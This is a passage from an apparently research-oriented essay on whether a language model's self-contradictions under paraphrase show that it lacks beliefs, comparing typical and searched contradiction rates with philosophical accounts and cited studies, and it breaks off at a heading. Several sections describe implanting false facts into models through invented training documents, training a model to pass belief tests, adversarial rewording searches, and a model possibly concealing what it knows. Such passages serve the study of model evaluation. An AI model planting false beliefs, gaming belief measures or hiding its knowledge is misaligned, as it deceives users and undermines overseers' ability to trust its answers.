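In a search, wrongly rejecting a paraphrase often does less harm than wrongly accepting one, because the search can continue after a rejection. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 20% of good paraphrases at random. If the search finds three good paraphrases that change the model's answer, the chance that the checker rejects all three is 0.8%. If it finds only one, the chance is 20%. Strict checking is therefore most likely to miss real contradictions on questions where the model rarely contradicts itself.

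Checkers probably don't reject good paraphrases at random. A strict checker may be especially likely to reject long, unusual wordings like many of those that succeeded in SECA. The search would then miss the kind of wording that most often causes contradictions, and a low searched rate would apply only to plain paraphrases. To find out how many real violations a strict checker discards, researchers could run the same search with a strict and a lenient checker and have people review the results that only the lenient one accepts.

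## Does one contradiction show that a model lacks a belief?

On most accounts of belief, one contradiction does not show that a model lacks a belief. A contradiction that survives checking shows that the model is not perfectly coherent, but no person is perfectly coherent either, and people have beliefs. The accounts differ on how much contradiction rules out a belief, and on whether it matters how hard someone had to search for the contradiction.

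In an invented case, a model is asked in 100 different wordings when the Suez Canal opened. It answers 1869 to 99 of them and 1871 to the other. Reviewers agree that all the wordings mean the same thing, and the model gives the same answer to each wording when sampled again. Does it believe that the canal opened in 1869?

### The Dutch book

We can measure how strongly people believe a claim by asking what they would pay for a bet on it. Someone who is 60% sure of A should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if A is true. Suppose she would also pay 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 if A is false, and a bookmaker sells her both.

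| | A is true | A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on A, bought for $0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Bet on not-A, bought for $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

A set of bets that loses money whatever happens, like this one, is a Dutch book. If her prices had added up to 90 cents, the bookmaker would have bought both bets from her and made the same profit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to Frank Ramsey in 1926. Bruno de Finetti later called a person's degrees of belief coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them, meaning a set of bets that guarantees the person a loss. If the person's betting prices break the axioms of probability, such a set exists. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that if the prices obey the axioms, no set of bets of the permitted kind guarantees a loss. One such set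 is therefore enough to refute coherence, so coherence requires W, the worst case, to be zero.

Ramsey's objection to incoherence comes close to describing a paraphrase check. He wrote that an incoherent person's choice would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". Suppose the canal model puts the probability of an 1869 opening at 98% in 99 of the wordings and at 30% in the other. Even though 99 wordings agree, a trader can buy a $1 bet from the model for 30 cents in the odd wording, sell it back for 98 cents in any of the others, and keep 68 cents for certain.

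The model fails this standard, which tests whether its degrees of belief fit together and so assumes that it has them. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, describes one family of arguments for coherence as meant to show that incoherent degrees of belief are needlessly bad at a job such as guiding action. That criticism would make no sense if incoherent people had no degrees of belief.

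Philosophers also dispute whether incoherence is always irrational. An incoherent person can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who took the losing side of every bet would give her a sure gain. Bets that are acceptable one at a time may also be unacceptable together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus home. He might accept either of two $2 bets, but if he took both, he would risk having to walk.

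Logic and mathematics cause a bigger problem. Stricter versions of the probability axioms require every logical or necessary truth to have a probability of 1. Someone who does not know that mathematicians have proved Fermat's Last Theorem may reasonably be unsure of it, but she is then open to a sure loss. Nobody can remove every incoherence of this kind, so if incoherence meant having no beliefs, nobody would have beliefs.

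### How incoherent?

De Finetti's test gives only a yes or a no. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, describe two ways to measure how badly someone fails it. Both divide the sure loss by the money one side puts at stake. In the example with A and not-A, the buyer puts up $1.10 of the $2 total and the bookmaker puts up the other 90 cents. The rate of loss is the sure loss of 10 cents divided by the buyer's $1.10, or 1/11, and the rate of profit is the same 10 cents divided by the bookmaker's 90 cents, or 1/9.

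The bookmaker may choose whichever bets give the highest rate of profit. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will happen, and someone will pay 60, 70 and 20 cents for $1 bets on them. Selling her all three bets brings in $1.50 and costs $1. The profit is 50 cents on a contribution of $1.50, a rate of 1/3. Selling her only the first two guarantees a profit of 30 cents, but on a contribution of 70 cents, so the rate is 3/7.

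The rate of loss is a worst-case figure because the bookmaker can leave out bets, so consistent answers do not reduce the loss from an inconsistent one. For the canal model, the rate is 0.68/(0.98 + 0.70), or about 40%, whether 99 other wordings agree or only one does. But the measure does distinguish a reversal from a small change. If the odd wording had produced a probability of 95% instead of 30%, the rate of loss would have been about 3%.

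A reasoner whose probabilities are incoherent can still have good reasons to prefer one new probability to another, even though anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic. Suppose a bookmaker quotes 30 cents for each of three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. The prices add up to 90 cents, so he is already open to a sure loss. He must now quote a price for the second outcome on condition that the first does not happen. Under a formula from Schervish and colleagues, any price between about 43 and 57 cents leaves his opponent's best rate of profit unchanged. The ordinary rule for conditional probability gives 50 cents, which is in that range. Likewise, a model's contradiction about the Suez Canal does not discredit what it says about the Panama Canal.

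### Bets that someone could actually find

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, start from a problem that logical truths pose for coherence. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly coherent reasoner must then be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum, before doing any calculation. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, propose using their rates of incoherence to guide opinions about logic and mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues instead limit who may bet against the reasoner.

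In their set-up, a reasoner publishes probabilities every day for statements in a formal language. Anyone may buy or sell $1 bets on these statements, with the probabilities as prices, while a separate, slow process publishes theorems as it proves them. A trader is a program that places orders each day, with a running time on day n that is at most polynomial in n. On any given day, a trader's holdings have one value for each assignment of true and false to the statements that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values, over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

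Suppose a reasoner always charges 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if "1 + 1 = 2" is proved, and a trader buys one bet a day. The trader risks a limited sum before the proof appears, then gains 50 cents a day forever. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day, their algorithm gives each trader on a growing list a limited budget, combines them into one large trader, and looks for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. The resulting probabilities become coherent in the limit but can be badly incoherent on a particular day. On day 17, for example, a logical inductor might assign a probability of 1% to one statement and 12% to both that statement and another being true.

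De Finetti's test depends on whether any losing set of bets exists, just as the worst case depends on whether any violating variant exists. Logical induction is closer to a searched rate with a stated budget, since both depend on what an opponent with limited computing power can achieve. Under logical induction, a contradiction does no harm if no such opponent can exploit it.

The resemblance is only partial, because SECA is one search, while a logical inductor must withstand every efficient trader. A search budget also limits the work of finding a contradiction, whereas the limit on traders applies only to the work of using it. Someone could make a million tries to find the odd wording and then write a short program that already contains it. If the canal model's weights never change, and its two prices stay at 98 and 30 cents, that program makes 68 cents a day forever once the list of theorems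 includes the equivalence of the two wordings. For a model that never learns, the bounded standard is therefore about as strict as the original one.

The standard is far more lenient for a reasoner that does learn. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor would still be one if all its probabilities were set to zero on the 23rd day, provided it went back to normal afterwards. Any finite number of bad days is acceptable. No computable rule can predict how long the reasoner will take to become nearly certain of each provable statement, so a tester cannot set a deadline for declaring that it has failed. A searched rate, by contrast, describes a fixed model after a fixed number of tries.

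Under logical induction, then, whether a model corrects a contradiction matters more than whether it contradicted itself in the first place. In the canal case, a tester would check whether the odd answer disappears after someone points it out, and whether similar answers disappear too.

### Belief as a pattern

Many philosophers define belief by what a believer tends to do, and don't require the believer to be fully consistent. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means having enough of the dispositions that typically go with it. Someone who believes that the canal opened in 1869 will usually say so when asked, rely on it when working out other dates, and be surprised to read otherwise. People can have some of these dispositions and lack others. A man who is slowly forgetting an old acquaintance's surname might pick it out of a list but be unable to recall it unaided. Schwitzgebel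 calls such cases in-between believing, and thinks a plain yes or no would misdescribe them.

On this account, the canal model is close to a clear case of belief, judged by its direct answers alone. The relevant figure is the typical rate, and one exception in a hundred changes little. An exception matters even less if something about the situation explains it, as tiredness explains a slip of the tongue. If the wording that produced the exception is long and convoluted, it may excuse the exception in this way, but the exception counts for more if most people would ask the question with that wording.

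However, answering a question directly is only one of the dispositions relevant to belief. Suppose a model gives 1869 for all 100 wordings but, when asked how old the canal was in 1900, nearly always answers 29. It is a worse candidate for having the belief than a model that answers 31 but gets one of the wordings wrong. A low typical rate of inconsistency on paraphrases is therefore weaker evidence of belief than a similar rate over many kinds of related questions.

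Daniel Dennett says we take the intentional stance when we predict what something will do by assuming that it is rational and has certain beliefs and goals. In his view, if such predictions are reliably correct, the thing has those beliefs, and there is no further fact to discover. Assuming that the model believes the canal opened in 1869 correctly predicts 99 of its 100 answers.

How good the assumption is depends on who picks the wording. If users arrive at the odd wording once in a million conversations, someone predicting the model's answers can ignore it and lose almost no accuracy. If an attacker uses it every time, the prediction will fail every time. A developer and a critic can therefore both have a useful description of the same model, though this doesn't settle which of them is right about the belief.

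Some philosophers think belief requires more coherence. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes Donald Davidson's view that we can make sense of someone as having beliefs only if those beliefs form a largely coherent system. An attitude that fits with nothing else would not be a belief. Because the system only has to be largely coherent, one contradiction that took a long search to find hardly matters. A model that violates about half of all negation checks on a subject, as o1-mini did on news questions, has a weaker claim to having beliefs about that subject. On Davidson's view, a typical rate of 50% is therefore much stronger evidence against belief than a searched rate of 50%.

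#### Limited checking

Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that belief requires a person to draw some of the conclusions that follow from her beliefs and to remove some of the inconsistencies among them, but not all. Nobody could do all of this. A complete truth table for 100 independent statements has about 10³⁰ rows, and a computer checking a trillion rows a second would need about 40 billion years to finish.

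This makes the search budget relevant to belief. A person who says in consecutive sentences that an event has a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening has missed an easy contradiction. Missing one that appears only after 270 guided rewordings is much more excusable. Of the measures discussed so far, a searched rate with a small budget comes closest to what Cherniak's view needs. But the number of tries is only a rough guide to how easy a contradiction is to notice, because a tester may need thousands of tries to find two short questions whose answers plainly conflict when placed side by side.

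#### Fragments

David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He concluded that his beliefs were divided into fragments, each of them consistent, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. Because he never used them all at once, he did not go on to believe everything that follows from a contradiction.

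The canal model might also have fragments, with 99 wordings calling up one and the last wording calling up another. A tester could check this by asking related questions in the style and setting of the odd wording, such as whether ships were passing through the canal in 1870. If the answer is now no, and the model's other answers also fit 1871, the odd answer belongs to a second body of opinion. If the answer is yes, the odd answer doesn't fit with the related ones, and on Davidson's view there is little reason to call it a belief.

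Fragmentation is too easy to invoke unless the tester checks which answers change together. The psychologists Sommer and Lombrozo raise a similar objection in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, arguing that if fragments are as small as single statements, it is unclear that they explain anything. A count of violations, whether typical or searched, cannot settle whether fragmentation explains a model's contradictions.

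#### The preface paradox

Inconsistent beliefs can be reasonable. In 1965 David Makinson described an author who believes every claim in her book but writes in the preface that some of them are surely wrong. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims and she is 99% sure of each. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She has good reason to believe each claim and good reason to believe that at least one is false, although these 301 beliefs cannot all be true.

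Her probabilities are coherent, so nobody can make a Dutch book against them. The inconsistency appears only when we turn them into plain beliefs. A consistency check that treats a model's answers as plain beliefs can therefore report a violation where there is no fault. If a model says yes to each of 300 claims and no to "Are all of these true?", its answers may just reflect a small chance of error in each claim.

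The paradox shows why a high searched rate over many questions need not undermine any particular belief. The author can expect a determined critic to find a mistake somewhere in the book and still reasonably believe what she wrote on page 40. The paradox does not justify the canal model's contradiction, because the model's two answers concern a single question, so there are no small doubts to add up.

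### Standards for language models

Herrmann and Levinstein would look for the canal belief inside the model. They propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like, and all four come in degrees:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic or probability, and rewording a sentence does not change it.
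- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing its output.

They do not expect perfect coherence, since people lack it too. But they ask what a model really believes if its readings for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" are very different. They think a contradiction weakens the case for belief, and that how much it does so depends on the other evidence.

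Researchers usually read such representations with a probe, a small separate model that takes the language model's internal activity as input and labels a statement as true or false. The probe's errors are another possible source of contradictions. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe that reached high accuracy on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probe had probably learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original statements, rather than truth itself. Its contradictory readings showed that it was unreliable, but we can't tell from them what the language model believed.

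Passing a coherence test proves little by itself, either. A probe meant to find "this is true" could instead find "most Westerners believe this", because the two can follow much the same pattern of consistency. It helps to also require that the model use the representation, which a researcher can test by altering it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. If pushing the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes a model recommend a newspaper for a walk in the rain, the model was probably relying on that representation.

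For the canal model, this approach separates two cases that typical and searched rates based on answers cannot distinguish. The internal representation might encode 1869 for all 100 wordings, while a later step produces 1871 for one of them. The belief would then be intact, and the fault would lie in how the model uses it. Or the representation itself might change with the wording, which would make it less coherent.

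Herrmann and Levinstein preferred internal evidence partly because language models in 2024 did little except produce text. That reason is weaker now that models carry out long tasks as agents, since researchers have more behaviour from which to infer beliefs. Their other reason, that researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal activity directly, still holds.

#### Moore's paradox

An answer conflicts with a belief only if it is an assertion. An actor who reads from a script that the canal opened in 1871 has not contradicted himself, and neither has a model that continues a story about vampires. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise the difference between asserting something and merely saying it. They used sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed in 1942.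 Both halves can be true, but it is absurd to assert them together, because asserting something implies that you believe it.

The team asked twelve models whether 200 of Moore's sentences made sense when a speaker called Robin sincerely said them. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. Overall, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Three rewordings and two versions with extra material in the middle did not lead any family of models to accept the sentences more often.

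The models changed their judgments when Robin was only reading the first half of a Moore sentence aloud from a worksheet. With reasoning switched on, acceptance of the sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points. Acceptance rose by 6 points for ordinary sentences and fell by 4 for a Moore sentence whose first half was not on the worksheet. So the models were responding to whether Robin was asserting the claim.

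These judgments would look very consistent on a paraphrase check, but a second experiment found a different inconsistency. The team described twelve situations and asked each model what Robin would be likely to say in them. Separately, they asked which situations she might be in if she said a particular sentence. The two sets of answers should match. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that something is true but believes it is false. Most models answered that she would deny it rather than use Moore's sentence. Yet when told that she had used Moore's sentence, they named this situation as a likely explanation.

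With reasoning on, the models accepted 27% to 58% of the situations that their own earlier answers had ruled out, depending on the model family. Those rates were lower without reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recall a rule about such sentences. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in their written reasoning more than 89% of the time.

The experiments test how models understand assertion by other people, and they do not show whether a model's own answers express beliefs.

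### The comparison with people

Sommer and Lombrozo looked for inconsistent beliefs that people hold at the same time. They asked 500 adults sets of three questions, such as whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. They counted anyone who answered "I don't know" to any question in a set as consistent. When the questions came in this order, 20.5% of participants contradicted themselves. Only 8% did when the order was reversed, so that they had just thought about mammals when they were asked whether whales have hair.

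Some of these people may have changed how they understood a question, without having inconsistent beliefs. To check this, a second study with 274 participants added deliberately ambiguous questions. For example, someone may say that all ducks lay eggs, meaning every species, and then say that male ducks don't. Only 8% of those who contradicted themselves on the ambiguous questions attributed the contradiction to their own answers, compared with 42% on questions like the one about whales. By the strictest count, 8% of all participants contradicted themselves, wanted to revise an answer and said that the original answer had been wrong.

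The natural conclusion is that these 8% had conflicting beliefs about whales and had never compared them, not that they had no beliefs about whales. Sommer and Lombrozo argue that human beliefs are normally inconsistent, and that people correct inconsistencies mostly when they think of the conflicting beliefs together. Similarly, models can become more coherent when they get all the questions in one conversation.

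Confirming inconsistent beliefs by pointing out a contradiction is harder with models than with people. If a person sees both of her answers and says "I was wrong", that is fairly good evidence about what she believed. A model may say the same because it tends to agree with whoever is questioning it.

The 20.5% is a fixed-set rate, although the researchers wrote the questions and chose their order to bring out contradictions. Finding a searched rate for people would be much harder, because they remember earlier questions and get tired. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan came closest in 2020, though they studied choices instead of beliefs. They trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in simple games, trained a second program to manipulate the imitation, and used that program on real people. In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options, and the program decided when each would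 give a reward. It had to assign the same number of rewards to both, but its timing led people to favour the option it had picked in advance.

People are thus also easier to mislead when an opponent has trained against a model of them. The experiment did not measure how often a search could make them contradict themselves. A tester can put forty wordings of the same question to a language model in forty fresh sessions, which is impossible with a person. A model's searched rate and the 20.5% for people are therefore different quantities, and comparing them could easily make the model's beliefs look less real than ours.

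## Which figure should support which claim about belief?

A typical rate is better evidence of what a model usually says, while a searched rate is better evidence of whether it will keep its answer when someone tries to change it. Neither rate is enough to show that the model believes something, because believing something also involves using it and connecting it with other knowledge. Researchers have tested how well several kinds of agreement predict whether an answer is right and whether the model will keep to it.

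### What agreement predicts

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, asked whether a model keeps to a fact more firmly when it also knows the facts around it. They collected 2,000 facts and had a language model write simple questions about each correct answer. After automatic checks and a review by three experts, about eight related questions per fact remained. If a model answers the original question correctly with frequency p₀ and the m related questions with frequencies p₁ to pₘ, its neighbourhood consistency is

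S = p₀ · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m).

The second factor is a geometric mean, so one weak answer lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Suppose a model always gets the fact and seven of eight related questions right, but gets the eighth right only 10% of the time. Its score is 0.75, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.89. If the model never gets the eighth question right, its score is zero. Despite its name, the score measures correctness, so a model with coherent but false beliefs would score badly.

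In a pilot study by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 tries. They then showed it invented answers from other AI agents, who all gave the same plausible wrong answer, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. They call this kind of interference mild, but unanimous false testimony is fairly strong pressure, and a model might reasonably treat it as evidence. The size of the fall also depends on the set-up. In the main experiment, the same model faced a unanimous wrong majority and still got 62% right on facts with low neighbourhood scores and 81% on facts with high ones.

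The main experiment used only facts for which a model had given the same answer every time, so repeating the question would have given them all the same score. The team compared the 35% of facts with the highest neighbourhood scores and the 35% with the lowest. When a single peer made a wrong or distracting remark, accuracy fell by 11% to 19% on the high-scoring facts, depending on the model, and by 23% to 29% on the low-scoring ones.

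In one of the failures, a model answered Belfast every time it was asked in which city in Waldo County, Maine, a railway began. But when asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it said no. After reading that "verified records" put Burnham Junction in that county, it changed its answer to Burnham Junction. A search over paraphrases of the railway question could easily have missed this weakness.

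The score may partly measure how famous a fact is. Median popularity on a ten-point scale was about 7 for high-scoring facts and 4 for low-scoring ones, and the low-scoring facts were also harder. Researchers would have to compare equally well-known facts to separate the effect of fame from what the score is meant to measure. Xu and colleagues also say they have not checked the score against people's judgements of genuine understanding.

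*Is This Your Final Answer?* measures agreement by putting an irrelevant sentence before the question. For example, a question about which EP Rosalía released in 2019 follows the remark that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. The score, called cross-contextual consistency, is 1 minus a distance between the model's answers with and without such sentences, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The study covers 26 models, 16 on six benchmarks and 10 on only one.

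The table shows how well this score and three others predicted whether an answer was correct, averaged over the sixteen models. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Benchmark | Irrelevant context | Same prompt repeated | Paraphrases | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
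| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| School statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

Agreement between answers predicts correctness fairly well on most of these benchmarks, and much better than the model's stated confidence does. Agreement over paraphrases, which is close to a typical rate, did slightly worse on all six benchmarks than agreement over repeats of the same prompt. *Is This Your Final Answer?* attributes this partly to paraphrases that change the meaning of the question. On school statistics, every measure did about as well as guessing. That benchmark includes a cluster of questions on which models give the same wrong answer in every context, and no measure of consistency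 can identify those errors.

None of these experiments searched for contradictions, so they don't show what a searched rate predicts. A tester could record how many tries a search takes to find a contradiction on each question, then check whether the model is wrong or gives in to pressure more often on the questions that took fewer tries. If there is no such link, a searched contradiction would be weak evidence about anything beyond the wording that produced it.

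### Beliefs that researchers implanted

Tests of a model's beliefs are hard to judge because nobody can look up what the model really believes. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) approached this problem by trying to implant false beliefs and comparing them with a model's genuine knowledge. The study used 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It tried three methods: putting the fact in a persuasive prompt, editing the parts of the model associated with it, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents that assumed it was true.

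They count a belief as deep if the model uses it in related tasks, defends it under scrutiny, and represents it internally the same way as genuine knowledge. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should write 450 into the code for a smart oven and allow for the extra heat when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

Editing mostly failed these tests of use. Prompting and training on invented documents both worked for most of the facts, so on these tests alone the two methods would have looked about equal. Slocum and colleagues also told the models that someone had trained them on something false and asked them to reason from first principles. In another test, they had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the implanted fact for four turns, adapting its objections to the replies. Under these challenges, the prompted models often gave up the fact, while the models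 trained on documents mostly defended it unless it was wildly implausible.

A model that passed one test could fail another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the error in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as the error. A yes or no answer about whether the model believed the law would leave out one of these results.

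The same team found that fixed and searched tests of the models' internals gave different results. A standard probe, trained on general true and false statements, classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. The team then trained a probe specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, testing it each time on a subject left out of its training. In a smaller model, this probe caught most of the falsehoods, though not the most plausible ones. However, the invented documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up on that difference rather than on disbelief.

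A developer can also train a model to pass tests of belief. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact stated in a marked place before the document. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in that place as its own knowledge. For most kinds of fact, the model used a new fact in estimates and causal reasoning nearly as often as a model trained on that fact alone. However, it gave up the new fact more readily when a user pushed back.

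Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. The model did better on several tests, but they warn that the tests are now harder to trust because the reward was based on their main measure of belief. A typical or searched rate would also become harder to trust if a developer trained a model to lower it. The model might become more coherent, or it might only learn to repeat itself on the kinds of question in the test.

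### The case against relying on searched failures

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns researchers not to treat failures they have deliberately collected as evidence of general incapacity. Suppose one model answers 99.9% of questions correctly and another answers 60%. For each model, someone collects 500 questions that it gets wrong. Both models score zero on their own collections, so the scores don't show that one is far more accurate. Careful human readers sometimes disagree with the majority about what a sentence implies, so someone could also build a test on which a careful reader scores zero.

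A list of contradictions found by a search leaves out the questions on which the search failed. A searched rate is better because it includes those questions. But if the search runs long enough, the rate may approach 100% even for a model that nearly always agrees with itself, and it is then weak evidence of what the model knows.

Bowman also thinks understating what models can do causes harm. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. People who underestimate current systems will also be badly prepared for stronger ones.

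Citing old results makes this worse. In 2017, Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to a reading test, and the score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the same altered test, but researchers kept citing the original result as if it described current systems.

### The case against relying on typical rates

The strongest reply is that even a low rate of inconsistency can produce many conflicting answers when a model is widely used. A test of 500 independent checks with no violations is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million similar questions a day could give 600,000 daily answers that conflict with what the model normally says. A larger random sample would narrow the range, but measuring a rate of one in a million this way would take millions of checks.

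A more precise typical rate doesn't help if users are hostile, because an attacker who finds one wording that makes a model reverse itself can use it every time and share it with others. A typical rate also ignores how much harm an error could do. It counts a contradiction about a canal's opening date the same as one about the maximum dose of a drug. An assistant that gives the right dose for 9,999 wordings out of 10,000 has a typical rate of 0.01%, but the wrong dose it gives for the remaining wording could kill someone.

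Bowman's argument shows that a model may know when the canal opened even if someone finds a contradiction after hundreds of tries. The reply shows that 99.99% agreement does not prove that a hospital can rely on the model's answers about doses. Confusion arises when people use "believes" for both knowledge and reliability. A developer who says that an assistant believes two drugs are dangerous together may mean only that it has learned this, but a doctor may take it as a promise that the assistant will always warn her. The developer needs a low typical rate over varied questions, while the doctor needs both that and a low searched rate.

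### Matching claims to evidence

In this table, p is a statement such as "the Suez Canal opened in 1869".

| Claim | Evidence needed | What neither rate can show |
|---|---|---|
| "It usually says p" | A typical rate for p itself, over wordings like those of real users | Whether p is true |
| "It believes p" | Low typical rates on paraphrases and related questions, and use of p in tasks | Whether the model is only following an instruction or playing a part |
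| "Its beliefs do not conflict" | A check of every relevant set of questions | That no conflict exists outside the questions asked |
| "It will hold to p under questioning" | A searched rate, where the search is a questioner who adapts to the answers | Whether it holds to p out of belief or stubbornness |
| "It knows p but says otherwise" | Reliable use of p elsewhere, internal evidence, and a condition that predicts when the answer changes | Whether it is hiding p or failing to recall it |

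Even the weak claim that a model usually says p requires testing p itself, with many wordings of the question. A model can have a low typical rate of inconsistency over many facts and still be inconsistent on a few, and p might be one of them. If 98 out of 100 answers agree, the true rate of agreement for that kind of wording is probably between 93% and 99%.

To test for belief, the tester should also ask related questions, such as how old the canal was in 1900, each in a separate session. A contradiction found by search still counts against the belief, but less so if the search was long. The tester can also write new questions similar to the one that failed and ask them without further search. If the model answers these consistently, the failure was probably isolated.

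The claim that a model's beliefs do not conflict is easy to refute but almost impossible to establish. If a search finds no conflict on any of 300 questions, the tester can be 95% confident that the same search would find one on less than about 1% of similar questions. This limits the searched rate but not the worst case. A complete check is possible only for a small closed set of answers, such as Andrews and Sarkar's 14 forecasts.

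A fixed list of challenges is too weak to test whether a model will hold to p, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues showed with their trained questioner. A report should state how many turns the questioner had and whether it could invent evidence. Challenging the model on questions it first got wrong also helps. If the model defends its errors as firmly as its correct answers, its firmness is little evidence of what it knows.

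The claim that a model knows p but says otherwise needs the most evidence, because a contradiction shows only that the model gives both answers. Suppose a model says 1871 whenever a user claims to be an examiner, but uses 1869 in calculations during the same conversations. Concealment becomes a serious possibility if the user's claim also predicts the change on new questions and the model's internal activity fits 1869 throughout. Without the calculations and the internal evidence, the user's claim might just lead the model to recall a different date.

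### Measures between the average and the worst case

Instead of the average or the maximum, a tester can report a quantile, the value below which a stated share of results falls. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) compute quantiles of accuracy over many prompt templates. They take the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert at writing prompts might achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user with no such skill might get.

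In a test of 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates, the gap between the best and worst templates within a single subject was around 10 percentage points for most models. The gap was much smaller when scores were averaged over all 57 subjects, because templates that did badly in one subject often did better in another.

Running every template on every question is expensive, so Maia Polo and colleagues run a small sample and estimate the rest. In the simplest version, the chance that template i gives the right answer to question j is

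1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))),

where θᵢ is how well the template works and βⱼ is how hard the question is. Each answer then provides information about a template and a question at once. Their method estimated quantiles over the 100 templates accurately for the cost of about two ordinary runs. The median needed the fewest answers and the extreme quantiles needed more.

A quantile ignores how bad the results beyond it are. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a measure for image classifiers that takes every result into account but gives more weight to the bad ones. If v is the size of a violation, the measure is

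M(q) = (average of v^q)^(1/q).

At q = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as q grows it approaches the largest value. Suppose two models each forecast an event in 100 different wordings, and v is how far each forecast is from the same model's forecast for the original wording. Model A's forecast shifts by 5 percentage points on every wording. Model B's shifts by 2 points on 95 wordings, by 30 points on four and by 80 points on one.

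| Measure, in percentage points | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average, q = 1 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 95% quantile | 5 | 2 |
| 99% quantile | 5 | 30 |
| q = 2 | 5 | 10.2 |
| q = 10 | 5 | 50.5 |
| Largest | 5 | 80 |

Model B looks more consistent by the average and the 95% quantile, but much less consistent by the other four measures. Rankings of image classifiers can also reverse depending on the measure. On a standard set of small photographs, an ordinary classifier had an average loss of 0.45 under random changes, compared with 0.73 for one trained to resist attacks. At q = 100, the figures were 2.72 and 0.74.

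When q is large, a few rare results dominate the measure, so random sampling underestimates it. If a tester samples 20 of Model B's 100 wordings, there is an 80% chance of missing the one that is off by 80 points. If the largest error in the sample is a single wording that is off by 30 points, the estimate at q = 10 is 22, while the true value is 50.5. Rice and colleagues therefore sample in a way that gradually favours high losses. For the ordinary photograph classifier at q = 100, random sampling gave 1.15 instead of 2.72.

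The measure also works for yes-or-no violations if the tester computes it for each question and then averages over the questions. A question whose answer flips on 1% of its wordings contributes 0.01 at q = 1, 0.1 at q = 2 and 0.63 at q = 10. As q grows, the contribution of every question with any violating wording approaches 1, so the average moves from the typical rate towards the worst case.

Robey and colleagues object that the value of q is hard to choose and has no clear meaning. This objection is fair for a figure meant for the public. Most readers can understand that a forecast moved by no more than 2 points on 95% of wordings, but few could interpret a power mean of 50.5 at q = 10. For most reports, two or three quantiles and the largest violation found would be more useful than a power mean.

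### A complete report of one result

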